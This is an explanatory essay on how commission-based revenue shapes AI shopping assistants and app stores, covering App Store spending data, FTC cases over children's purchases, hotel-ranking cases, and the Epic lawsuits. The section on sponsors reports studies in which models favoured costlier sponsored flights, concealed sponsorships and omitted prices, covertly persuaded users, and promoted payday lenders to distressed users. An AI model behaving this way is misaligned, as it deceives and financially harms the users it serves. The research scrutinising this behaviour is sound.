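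A budgeting app succeeds when people spend less. Suppose the app costs $5 a month, of which the assistant provider keeps $1.50, and it persuades a user to cut $300 from their monthly shopping. If $100 of that would have gone through the assistant's checkout at a 4% commission, the provider gains $1.50 a month from the app and loses $4 from the shopping. It would have earned more if the app had failed to reduce the user's spending.

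Advertising doesn't solve this, because shops pay less to reach people who have stopped buying. A flat subscription to the assistant works best, since someone who saves $300 a month has a good reason to keep paying for it. The commission puts the provider at odds with the budgeting app's developer only because the provider also takes a share of other sales.

### What a spending cap costs

If the companion app has 1,000 users, and 20 of them spend $200 a month each while the rest spend nothing, the app takes in $4,000 a month. A provider with a 30% commission earns $1,200 of that.

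If the provider caps purchases at $50 a month and nobody else starts paying, the twenty heavy spenders bring in $1,000 a month and the provider's share falls by $900 to $300. The developer loses $2,100 a month, so it won't ask for a cap either. To make up for the loss, the app would need another 60 people to start spending $50 each, which would quadruple the number of paying users.

Suppose instead that the provider earned its $1,200 from ads, at $1.20 per user. A cap on purchases would not reduce its revenue, but a limit on hours might. It would also have some reason to care about all 1,000 users. Under the commission, it earns nothing from 980 of them, and losing one heavy spender costs it $60 a month.

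The user may or may not benefit from spending the $200. An architect might happily pay that much for a drafting app that saves days of work, but the provider would earn the same $60 from someone who spent it on gifts for a chatbot. The commission by itself gives the provider no reason to find out whether the user benefited.

### Heavy spenders in Apple's App Store

The twenty users are invented, but Apple's real figures are fairly similar. They came out when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its 30% commission and its payment rules. After the 2021 trial, the judge made detailed findings about where the App Store's money came from.

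In 2016, games made up about a third of app downloads but 81% of the store's billings. The spending was also very uneven. The judge's figures for the third quarter of 2017 divide all Apple accounts by how much they spent in those three months:

| Spending in the quarter | Share of accounts | Share of App Store billings |
|---|---|---|
| More than $450 | Less than 0.5% | 53.7% |
| $15 to $450 | 7.4% | 41.5% |
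| Less than $15 | 10.8% | 4.9% |
| Nothing | 81.4% | 0% |

In 2017, the top 1% of game players produced 64% of game billings and spent an average of $2,694 each. At a 30% commission, Apple would have earned about $808 from each of them.

The top 6% of Apple's gaming customers accounted for 88% of game billings. When planning its games strategy, Apple noted that it should primarily consider the effect on "engagement and spend of this 6%". This is direct evidence that a store paid by commission gave special attention to the people who spent the most, but it doesn't show that Apple set out to make them spend more than was good for them.

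It is also unclear from the figures why these people spent so much. The judge thought they appeared to be buying on impulse, but said the trial had produced little evidence about this and that the question was outside the case. (Players of casino-style games have since made similar complaints in court.) Some heavy spenders may have been well-off adults with an expensive hobby.

This would probably happen less with an assistant that sells vases, because people have room for only so many, whereas a game can keep selling coins indefinitely. If an assistant provider starts taking a percentage of digital extras sold in a chat, the App Store's record will become much more relevant.

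### Children who bought without asking

App stores collected commissions on some purchases that the person paying never intended. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought consumer protection cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases children made inside apps. Apple and Google settled, while Amazon fought the case and lost.

| Store | What the FTC objected to | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
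| Apple | Entering a password for one purchase allowed 15 minutes of unlimited further purchases, and Apple didn't tell parents | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | No password at first; later, a password request that didn't describe the charge and allowed 30 minutes of further purchases | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | No password at first; later, a password only for single charges over $20, and then undisclosed windows of 15 minutes to an hour | More than $70 million made available |

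The sums could be large for a family. One parent told the FTC that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the app Tap Pet Hotel. Apple's standard 30% commission on that would be $780.

Amazon's case is the most revealing because the FTC obtained messages its employees wrote at the time. Amazon introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, and by December staff were calling the situation a "near house on fire". In March 2012 Amazon began asking for a password on charges above $20. One employee said it was "much easier to get upset about" a $99 purchase than a $20 one. The change dealt with the charges most likely to make parents angry, but a child could still make any number of smaller ones. The FTC (2014) alleged that Amazon didn't obtain proper consent until June 2014, and then only on its newer devices.

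The 30% commission meant that Amazon earned money from purchases it should have prevented, but it may not have been the main reason for the design. Even if every dollar of the $70 million came from an unauthorized purchase, Amazon's share was about $21 million over four and a half years, which is not much for a company of its size. Amazon may have cared more about making purchases easy, and it defended its design in court by arguing that customers like a smooth experience. The developers who lost eight in nine willing buyers on Alexa would also have had reason to want easier purchases.

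Joshua Wright, the only commissioner to vote against the Apple settlement, made the best case for Apple. In *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection* (2014), he accepts that some parents were harmed but argues that they were a tiny fraction of Apple's customers, and that nearly everyone else found the same 15-minute window a convenient way to buy things they wanted. He thought the FTC had not properly weighed that benefit against the harm.

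According to the FTC, the judge in Amazon's case answered the argument about convenience by saying that a store can offer a smooth purchase and still ask for clear consent first. One clear request might even be smoother than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts. That answer seems right for children's games, where the person tapping the screen is often not the person paying. It helps less with an adult who consents to every purchase and regrets the total.

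Tech Policy Press describes a complaint, made to the FTC after the settlements, alleging that most teenagers can still spend money on Apple devices without a parent's approval. The complaint cites a 2022 case involving more than $16,000.

### When refunds and reputation hold a provider back

A provider might reply that it has a strong incentive to prevent regretted purchases, because unhappy customers demand refunds and then leave. Wright makes a version of this argument when he contrasts Apple with a pornography business that promised free tours, charged people's cards anyway, billed them under disguised names and refused refunds. A company that puts its name on its products, bills clearly and gives refunds has more to lose from unhappy customers.

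How much a store loses on a refund depends on whether it recovers the developer's share. Suppose a child buys $100 of virtual coins, of which the store keeps $30 and the developer gets $70. If the parents complain and the store refunds the full $100 itself, it loses $70. Such a store loses money on careless sales once more than 30% of them are refunded. If it recovers the developer's $70, it loses only some administrative costs on each refund and still profits from every careless sale that nobody disputes.

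So it matters a great deal whether people notice a purchase. Amazon argued in court that its generous refunds meant customers hadn't been injured. The judge replied that Amazon was confusing the people who complained with those who had been harmed, since many had probably never realized they had bought anything. Those who did notice had to spend time getting their money back, which the judge counted as a further injury.

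Apple's experience is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Before the FTC settlement, Apple emailed 28 million customers who had bought something in a children's game and offered to refund unauthorized purchases. It received 37,000 claims, according to a memo by its chief executive, Tim Cook, quoted in iClarified's *Apple Settles With Federal Trade Commission Regarding App Store In-App Purchases*. That is about one claim for every 757 emails. Most of these customers may have had nothing to claim, but others may have ignored the email or forgotten a $5 charge from two years earlier. The FTC's chair, Edith Ramirez, thought Apple's effort fell short. *Apple to refund $32.5 mn for kids' app purchases* (2014) reports that the settlement also required Apple to tell parents about the 15-minute window.

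The form of the penalty can partly make up for customers' silence. Apple and Google each had to pay a minimum amount, and whatever parents didn't claim within a year would go to the FTC. Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents' Permission* (2016) reports that the FTC asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million from Amazon, but the judge ordered a year-long refund process instead. Without a fixed minimum, a company pays only the refunds that customers remember to request, so it pays nothing for harm they don't notice.

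Reputation has similar limits. It works well when customers can see the problem, know whom to blame and can easily go elsewhere. A shopper who receives a broken vase meets all three conditions, though with Instant Checkout the complaint would have gone to the shop. Google likewise used to send parents who wanted refunds to the app's developer first. A person attached to a companion chatbot may neither complain nor leave, even while spending far more than they can afford.

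ChatGPT Wallet has so far avoided the app stores' mistakes of 2011 because users approve each purchase. If agents start buying things on their own, as OpenAI expects, users' spending limits will have to prevent unauthorized purchases, as passwords were supposed to do in the app stores. If OpenAI were earning a commission by then, every user who chose a low limit could cost it money.

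## Recommendation: whether the assistant favours products that pay it

A commission gives an assistant provider a reason to want users to spend more and to buy some products over others. Supermarkets face a similar temptation, since brands pay them for the best places on the shelf. But a shopper who sees an expensive coffee at eye level can also see the cheap one below it. An assistant usually names a few products, and the user may never learn what it left out.

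An assistant may also present its choice as personal advice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, with phrases like "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%.

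According to OpenAI's help article *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can use what it remembers about a user when it chooses products to show. Someone who has mentioned a bad back and a recent bonus may get a better suggestion for a desk chair, but the same facts would also help an assistant sell them an expensive one.

### Ads, own products and commissions

One reason a provider may favor a product is paid placement, where a seller buys a position, as advertisers do in ChatGPT. Anthropic has ruled out ads for its assistant, Claude. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the company has promised no sponsored links or unrequested product placements.

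Self-preferencing means favoring one's own products. In September 2026 OpenAI launched tools for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper describes as a replacement for products like Google Docs and Notion. When someone asks ChatGPT for help with a presentation, it could now suggest Canva's app or OpenAI's own slides tool.

A commission can bias recommendations even if nobody has bought a placement and every seller pays the same standard rate, because the provider still earns more from some answers than from others. This may affect the answers without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant and releases the one that brings in more revenue per conversation. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that such a test can't distinguish a version that finds better matches from one that pushes people toward products with higher margins. The company might release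 the pushier version and believe it had improved the product.

### A $12 reason to recommend the worse chair

Suppose a user asks for a desk chair. Chair A costs $200 and is worth $250 to the user, and its seller pays the provider nothing. Chair B costs $300 and is worth $340 to the user, and its seller pays the provider a 4% commission, or $12.

If the assistant recommends B, the user is $10 worse off and the provider is $12 better off. The provider therefore does better with B unless it values each dollar of benefit to the user at $1.20 or more. It might value that benefit quite highly, because satisfied users come back, but probably not at $1.20 per dollar.

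The threshold depends on what each seller pays:

| Terms | A's seller pays | B's seller pays | Value the provider must put on $1 of user benefit to prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B's seller pays, at 4% | $0 | $12 | $1.20 |
| Both pay 4% | $8 | $12 | $0.40 |
| A's seller pays 4%, B's pays 10% | $8 | $30 | $2.20 |
| Both pay a flat $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

A uniform percentage cuts the threshold to 40 cents but still favors the more expensive chair. A flat fee removes the bias between the two chairs, but a $10 fee would be far too much on a $20 mug.

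No commission rate helps the options that earn the provider nothing, such as a shop that never signed up, a secondhand chair from a neighbor, or a $15 part that would fix the old chair. Even if the repair would leave the user $20 better off than buying chair B, the provider gives up $12 in commission by suggesting it. Buying nothing is often the best answer to a shopping question, and a commission always gives the provider a reason not to suggest it.

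In the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive said that accepting payment to put a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. He thought it was "probably okay" to take the same cut from whichever hotel ChatGPT judged best, provided nothing had influenced that judgment. But at 4%, OpenAI would earn $16 from a $400 room and $6 from a $150 one. An equal rate would still give it a reason to favour expensive rooms, so the arrangement's safety depends mostly on Altman's condition that nothing influences ChatGPT's judgment.

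### The hotel booking sites

Hotel booking sites have faced this choice for decades. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated several of them, partly out of concern that the commission a hotel paid could affect its place in search results. In February 2019 six sites, including Booking.com, Expedia and Trivago, agreed to tell customers when commission had affected the ranking. The agreement settled the matter without a court deciding whether any site had broken the law.

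Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel, and those sites pay it for each click. In January 2020 Australia's Federal Court found that Trivago had misled people by presenting itself as an easy way to find the cheapest rate, while its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid. Trivago's own data showed that the offer in the top position was not the cheapest in about two-thirds of listings. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million.

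Trivago charged per click rather than taking a commission, but this created the same incentive. The case was unusually easy to judge because all the offers were for the same hotel, so a higher price was a fairly clear sign of a worse deal. The court also had Trivago's data and expert evidence about its algorithm. Price is not such a simple benchmark when an assistant recommends one chair over a different one.

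### Telling a model about sponsors

A booking site's ranking follows a formula its engineers wrote, but a language model has more room for judgment, so it might resist favoring a sponsor if the user would lose out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models acting as assistants on a flight-booking site. Their system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message, encouraged the models to favor certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but left them free to put the user first. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

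Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models from the same companies may behave differently.

In another test, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight anyway in at least 81% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers, but when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which usually recommended the cheaper flight in the first test, almost never disclosed the sponsorship in this one.

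The models also favoured the sponsor more often when the user seemed well off (64% of trials) than when they seemed poor (49%). This is partly defensible, since an extra $700 matters less to a rich traveler. But it also means information about a user's finances can change which product an assistant recommends.

The size of the commission mattered little. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with twelve models and varied the rate for one of them, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a user with $50,000, that model recommended the sponsored flight in 78% of trials when the commission was 1% and in 82% when it was 20%. For a user with $500, the figures were 15% and 10%. Wu and colleagues had also found that models responded less consistently to the commission rate than to the user's interests.

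So these models mostly reacted to being told that some airlines were sponsors, rather than comparing $12 with $10 as the provider in the chair example does. If a commission does bias an assistant, the cause is more likely to be the instructions the company writes or the versions it chooses to release than the model calculating what the company would earn.

Some models followed such instructions even when the product was likely to do harm. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. Both models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time.

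### Whether people follow the advice, and whether they notice

Those tests used imaginary travelers, but for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 real people who often read e-books and let each choose one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

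Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought had been promoted. The last column shows the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
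| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but when the assistant argued for them, their share nearly tripled compared with the search page. A promise about ranking would therefore not cover what the assistant writes about each product, which is the most effective part of a recommendation.

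It is less clear that the participants were worse off. Each could give up the book for a $1 bonus, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. A provider paid by commission would have reason to push the more expensive products, and users would pay the difference.

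The books were free, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot can get people to part with money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, typically for about ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

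Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than spending $300 on a chair, so we shouldn't expect an assistant to triple a shop's sales. The effect was also no longer detectable when participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later. That matters less to a shop selling a chair, which only has to persuade the customer once, than to a charity that wants regular donors.

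In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over skilled debaters seemed to come from how much information it could provide. When they limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were persuaded by the number of factual claims and could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A user comparing chairs might likewise struggle to tell which claims are accurate in a long, confident answer about lumbar support.

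### What OpenAI promises

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that the merchant's fee didn't influence ChatGPT's product results and that items with the feature got no preference. That promise covered the choice of product, not the choice of seller. When ranking merchants that sold the same item, OpenAI did consider whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, as Marketing Dive reported. Buying in the chat was supposed to be quicker, which was a good reason to consider it. But the merchants with the quicker checkout also paid the fee, so no outsider could have told whether the speed or the fee moved a merchant up the list.

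At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's shopping help article said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". OpenAI had removed both statements by December 5. The article still says that product results are not ads. It lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller among the factors used to rank merchants.

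The edit came within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT Wallet, which relies on partnerships with card networks. It may reflect only legal caution, and it is not evidence that payments now affect the results. But users get little protection from a promise that OpenAI can remove from a help page without announcing it.

OpenAI's policy on suggesting apps is vaguer. When it opened its app directory in December 2025, OpenAI said it was experimenting with recommending apps during conversations, based on the context, the user's preferences and how people use the apps. It added that ChatGPT might recommend apps that "resonate with users". OpenAI didn't list payment as a factor, but it didn't rule it out. Automatic recommendations have since become a main way for developers to find customers in ChatGPT, so developers would have good reason to pay for them.

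### What an outsider could check

Anyone can test whether ChatGPT favours paying sellers by asking it for products, but the test takes a great many answers because its recommendations vary. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked it the same question twice, on average only 18% of the products named across the two answers appeared in both, though some of that variation came from ChatGPT writing the same product's name in different ways. If a new commission raised the share of recommendations that go to paying sellers from 50% to 55%, detecting the change by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,600 answers from before the commission and another 1,600 from after it.

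Collecting these answers in bulk would be much easier through OpenAI's API for developers, but the API behaves differently from the consumer version of ChatGPT. When both were asked the same questions less than a second apart, they had only 12% of their cited websites in common. The tests also used logged-out sessions, so they couldn't show how ChatGPT treats a user with two years of chat history.

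Comparing the assistant's recommendations before and after commissions requires a baseline, and now is a good time to record one, while OpenAI takes no commission on most purchases. Products and prices will also change, so testers would also need to follow some categories or countries where no commission applies.

EU regulation may make some of this easier. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. OpenAI must now undergo independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data.

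### Which remedies would help

The book experiment gives little reason to rely on disclosure, the usual remedy, because the warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure may affect providers more than users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling people about advertising made them see the AI as less neutral and trust it less. A provider that had to disclose its $12 before recommending the chair might decide that the money wasn't worth the loss of trust.

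Uniform rates help more, as the chair example shows, because they prevent a seller from buying favor with a higher rate. Outsiders can check them fairly easily if the provider publishes its fees. The provider would still earn more by recommending expensive products, and by recommending a purchase rather than none.

Separating recommendations from billing addresses the problem more directly. If the model has no information about who pays, it can't react to sponsors as the models in the flight tests did. But an assistant also chooses which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that asks about the feature where a favored product does best. If it asks a laptop buyer about battery life and never about weight, an unbiased ranking based on the buyer's answers may still put the wrong laptop first. The separation would therefore have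 to cover the whole conversation and the tests used to choose which version of the assistant the company releases.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which a general assistant would stay on the buyer's side and merchants who wanted a salesperson would run their own clearly labeled agents. This is appealing because people already know how to treat a salesperson. The assistant's provider would have to earn money elsewhere, for example from subscriptions.

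Users can also protect themselves to some extent. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten models that anyone can download and run, the rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 47% to 1%. However, the request more or less gave the model the right answer, and few shopping decisions depend on price alone. It also can't help with products that the assistant never found or that it left out of the list.

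These remedies depend on someone being able to check them. Liu suggests that a company or its auditor check by giving the same customer the same offer twice, once with the assistant's sales message and once with a plain description. In a trial with simulated travelers, the sales message led to 11 more acceptances out of 143 when one model played the traveler, and 5 more when another did. Liu chose travelers who were close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary bookings would be smaller. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from that of sales talk in general.

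The measurement also depends on the grader. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 flight recommendations, and the share counted as favoring the sponsor ranged from 47% to 71%. An auditor would have to fix the grading method in advance, or a company could choose whichever method gave it the best result. An auditor with access to internal records should also ask whether the company considered revenue per conversation when choosing which version of ChatGPT to release, since questioning ChatGPT from outside would not reveal that.

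## Controlling entry and payment: why a commission leads to rules against avoiding it

An assistant may recommend the right chair and earn its provider nothing, because the customer can read the recommendation and then pay somewhere else. Every company that depends on a percentage of sales has this problem. These companies respond with rules that affect which products they allow, how those products take payment, and what the products' developers may tell customers.

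### How a percentage leads to rules

Suppose an app sells a $10 monthly subscription through a store that keeps 30%, so the developer receives $7. On the developer's own website, a card processor charging 2.9% plus 30 cents would take 59 cents of the same $10. The developer could offer the subscription there for $8 and still keep $7.47. The customer would save $2 a month, the developer would earn 47 cents more, and the store would lose its $3.

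The customer and the developer both gain by bypassing the store, and the store can collect only on sales it knows about. Its simplest response is to require every app to use the store's payment system, which deducts the commission before paying the developer. But this achieves little if the app can show a button offering the same subscription for $8 on the web. So the store also adopts an anti-steering rule, which stops developers from telling users about ways to pay elsewhere. If a court makes the store allow the button, the store can still demand a commission on purchases users make after tapping it. Because the store doesn't process those payments, it has to make developers report them and agree to let it audit their accounts.

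Audits are a poor substitute for processing payments directly. When Apple planned for audits in 2023, its staff noted that collecting fees this way was manual and would not scale, and one forecast allowed for a 30% "collection risk". These details come from court rulings reprinted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which Apple asked the US Supreme Court to hear its dispute with Epic Games.

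A store that charged in some other way, such as 50 cents per download, would not need these rules, because its income would not depend on where people paid for their subscriptions. At a meeting in September 2021, Apple's staff listed a charge on downloads as an option and noted that it would affect a different set of developers. Makers of popular free apps would have started paying, while the maker of a game with a few heavy spenders would probably have paid much less.

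### Commissions, scams and rivals

A store may also ban outside payment links because some lead to scams or to a competing store. Epic runs its own store, which charges developers 12%. A link from an iPhone game to that store could cost Apple its commission on a sale, send the player to a payment page that Apple hasn't checked, and introduce the player to a rival. A ban on links addresses all three concerns, so Apple's managers don't have to decide which matters most to them.

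Outsiders can learn about a rule's purpose from where it applies. A safety rule ought to cover equally risky links with or without a commission. Apple takes no commission on physical goods, and an app that sells shoes can send users to an outside payment page without special permission from Apple or a warning screen. When Apple began allowing payment links for digital goods in the United States, it required both the permission and the warning. A fraudulent payment page can steal a card number as easily from someone buying shoes as from someone buying a digital item, so safety is a poor explanation for the difference. Apple could reply that it handles refunds and cancellations for digital purchases, and that users may wrongly expect the same help after following a link. That concern would justify a short notice.

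If a rival offers to pay a store's 30% commission in full, a store that only wants the commission should accept. Refusing suggests that the store wants to exclude the rival. Epic wanted to open a competing game store on the iPhone but could not, which restricts competition regardless of the commission.

### Epic v. Apple: the rule against telling customers

Before the lawsuit, Apple charged developers $99 to register and usually kept 30% of their digital sales, or 15% for some. Its guidelines barred apps from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways of paying. Developers could not use email addresses collected through the app to promote lower prices, and Apple's general policy stopped them from telling users about the 30% commission.

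In August 2020 Epic deliberately broke these rules by adding its own, cheaper payment option to Fortnite. Apple removed the game from its store, and Epic sued.

Apple won most of the case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) found that Apple had more than 55% of the market and "extraordinarily high profit margins", but that Epic had failed to prove Apple was an illegal monopolist. Apple could keep requiring its own payment system for in-app purchases. In a separate *Judgment*, the court ordered Epic to pay damages for breach of contract, including the 30% commission it had avoided on the roughly $12 million that Fortnite players had spent through the unauthorized payment option.

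Epic won its challenge to Apple's anti-steering rule, which stopped developers from telling users that they could buy the same subscription for less on a website. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found the rule to be unfair competition under California law. Apple had compared it to American Express's rule that shops may not encourage customers to use other cards. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the comparison because shoppers know that they can use other cards, such as Visa, while Apple's users might not know that they could buy a subscription elsewhere for less.

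She ordered Apple to stop barring developers from including buttons, links and other calls to action that lead to outside payment. The order did not mention commissions. It took effect in January 2024, after two rounds of appeals.

### The 27% fee

Apple then allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one. It subtracted 3 percentage points from its usual 30% to reflect the cost of processing payments. Apple's own estimates showed that processing would cost developers more than 3%. The dating company Bumble had told Apple the same thing in May 2023.

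On the $10 subscription, a developer who used a link would pay Apple $2.70 and the card processor 59 cents, leaving $6.71. That is 29 cents less than the $7 the developer would keep by using Apple's payment system. Some customers would also give up on the way to the website. Apple's staff called this "breakage". The table shows how much breakage a developer could tolerate at different fees before the link earned less than an in-app sale. It assumes the developer charges $10 in both places.

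| Fee on linked purchases | Developer keeps on a completed sale | Share of customers it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.41 | 25.6% |
| 12% | $8.21 | 14.7% |
| 20% | $7.41 | 5.5% |
| 27% | $6.71 | None; it loses money even if everyone completes the purchase |

Apple made a similar calculation in a June 2023 presentation to its executives. It identified a "tipping point" of breakage (sales lost when customers are sent outside the app to pay) beyond which developers would do better to stay with Apple's payment system, even if Apple charged no fee on links.

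### What the internal documents showed

Apple's executives had considered two plans in May 2023. One would charge nothing for linked purchases but restrict where links could appear and what they could look like. The other would charge a 27% commission and leave developers mostly free to design their links. Apple's staff estimated that the first plan would reduce the company's revenue by between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, and the second by tens of millions. Notes from a meeting that June record the trade-off that if Apple charged a commission, it would have to give developers better placement.

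Apple adopted the fee from one plan and the restrictions from the other. An app could show its link only once, and not on any page where users bought things through Apple. The link had to follow one of five templates and could not sit inside a visible button. It also could not log the user in automatically, though many ordinary links do. For video and news apps in Apple's discount programs, adding a link would also raise the commission on in-app sales from 15% to 30%.

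Anyone who tapped a link saw a full-screen warning. One of the employees who drafted it recommended the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Gonzalez Rogers did not believe his later testimony that designers use "scary" to mean that a message raises awareness.

The commission did not make this outcome inevitable. Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had sat through the trial and read the whole 180-page decision, argued against charging for links. Apple's finance chief, Luca Maestri, had done neither and wanted the fee. Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with Maestri.

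By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and half of those 34 had never sold anything inside their apps. Apple said developers needed more time, which was a fair point after four months. But Apple had already offered similar terms in South Korea and the Netherlands, where courts and regulators had also challenged its payment rules. By October 2022, only one developer had signed up across both countries.

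In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for willfully violating her order. She found that one of its finance executives had lied under oath about how the company chose the fee, and she asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case. She also banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app. Apple's *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026) acknowledges that developers have since begun using links. Apple had to drop both the fee and most of its design restrictions, so it's hard to know which had deterred developers more.

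### Apple's case and Epic's

Apple argues that developers who avoid its commission are using its technology without paying for it. When Epic sells a costume for a Fortnite character through a link, the player still sees the costume on an iPhone screen, in a game that Epic built with Apple's tools and that Apple's store delivers and updates. If Apple charged no commission on linked sales, a company as large as Epic could have all this for little more than $99 a year. The cost would then fall on developers who still used Apple's payment system, probably including many small ones with no website that customers trust. Apple also claims that a commission aligns its incentives with those of developers, and supporters of revenue sharing make the same claim for AI.

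On security, Apple's witnesses said that a link beside Apple's own purchase button could expose users to fraud or leave them unsure whom they were paying. They also said that links that log users in can pass information, such as location, to an outside site without the users' knowledge. Apple also argues that no court should punish a company for charging a fee that the order never mentioned.

Epic's case starts from the point that customers cannot choose a lower price they haven't heard about. If a link costs the developer more than Apple's own payment system, the developer won't include it and customers won't see it. Ben Simon of the exercise app Down Dog, a witness for Epic, explained why the link's placement also mattered. More than two-thirds of the people who subscribed inside his app did so from a page that appeared when they created an account or finished a trial, and Apple's rules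 kept the link off that page.

Epic also has a commercial interest in other companies' customers finding its store, which is part of its argument for an order that covers every developer. IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) quotes Epic's argument in its brief that an order limited to Epic would not address the full harm.

Apple's argument about payment is stronger than its argument about security. Gonzalez Rogers accepted in 2021 that Apple could charge for its intellectual property. But she also found that Apple had never tied its commission to the value of that property, and an Apple employee wrote in 2023 that the team had "struggled to land on ironclad pricing rationales". On security, Apple let developers use self-logging links for almost every other purpose, and none of its internal documents from the time mentioned the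 fraud risk its witnesses described. The restrictions may have protected some users, but there is little evidence that Apple designed them to do so.

### What the higher courts have decided

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the contempt finding. It reasoned that a high enough charge on links works as a ban, and compared Apple's fee to Maryland's attempt in the early 1800s to tax a national bank out of the state. However, the court held that a permanent ban on any commission went too far, and told Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider what Apple could charge (Nylen and Sisco, 2025, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*).

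The court also set a standard for links, and that standard could be useful elsewhere. Apple may stop a developer from making its link larger or more prominent than Apple's own purchase button, but it must allow the link to be equally prominent.

The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, but only on whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order whose text doesn't cover the conduct. It declined to consider whether the order should apply to developers other than Epic. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), sets argument for January 11, 2027. A ruling is expected by June, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. Justice Elena Kagan has twice refused to pause the proceedings in the meantime. Apple was still charging nothing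 on linked purchases in the United States in August, when it had to begin justifying a new fee to Gonzalez Rogers.

If Apple wins at the Supreme Court, a platform ordered to drop a rule could more safely replace it with a fee that has the same effect, until someone persuades a judge to change the order. The Court will not decide how much a platform can charge.

### Epic v. Google: paying developers to stay

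Google faced a different version of the problem because Android phones allow other app stores, so a large game company could leave Google's store and take its players along. Google required developers to use its payment system for digital goods sold through the store, but it also paid developers to stay.

Suppose a game earns $100 million a year through a store that keeps $30 million. If the developer would gain $15 million a year by leaving, after paying for its own store and losing some players, the original store can offer it $16 million a year to stay. The developer then gains $1 million more than it would by leaving, and the store keeps $14 million that it would otherwise lose. A small developer that couldn't credibly threaten to leave would keep paying the full rate.

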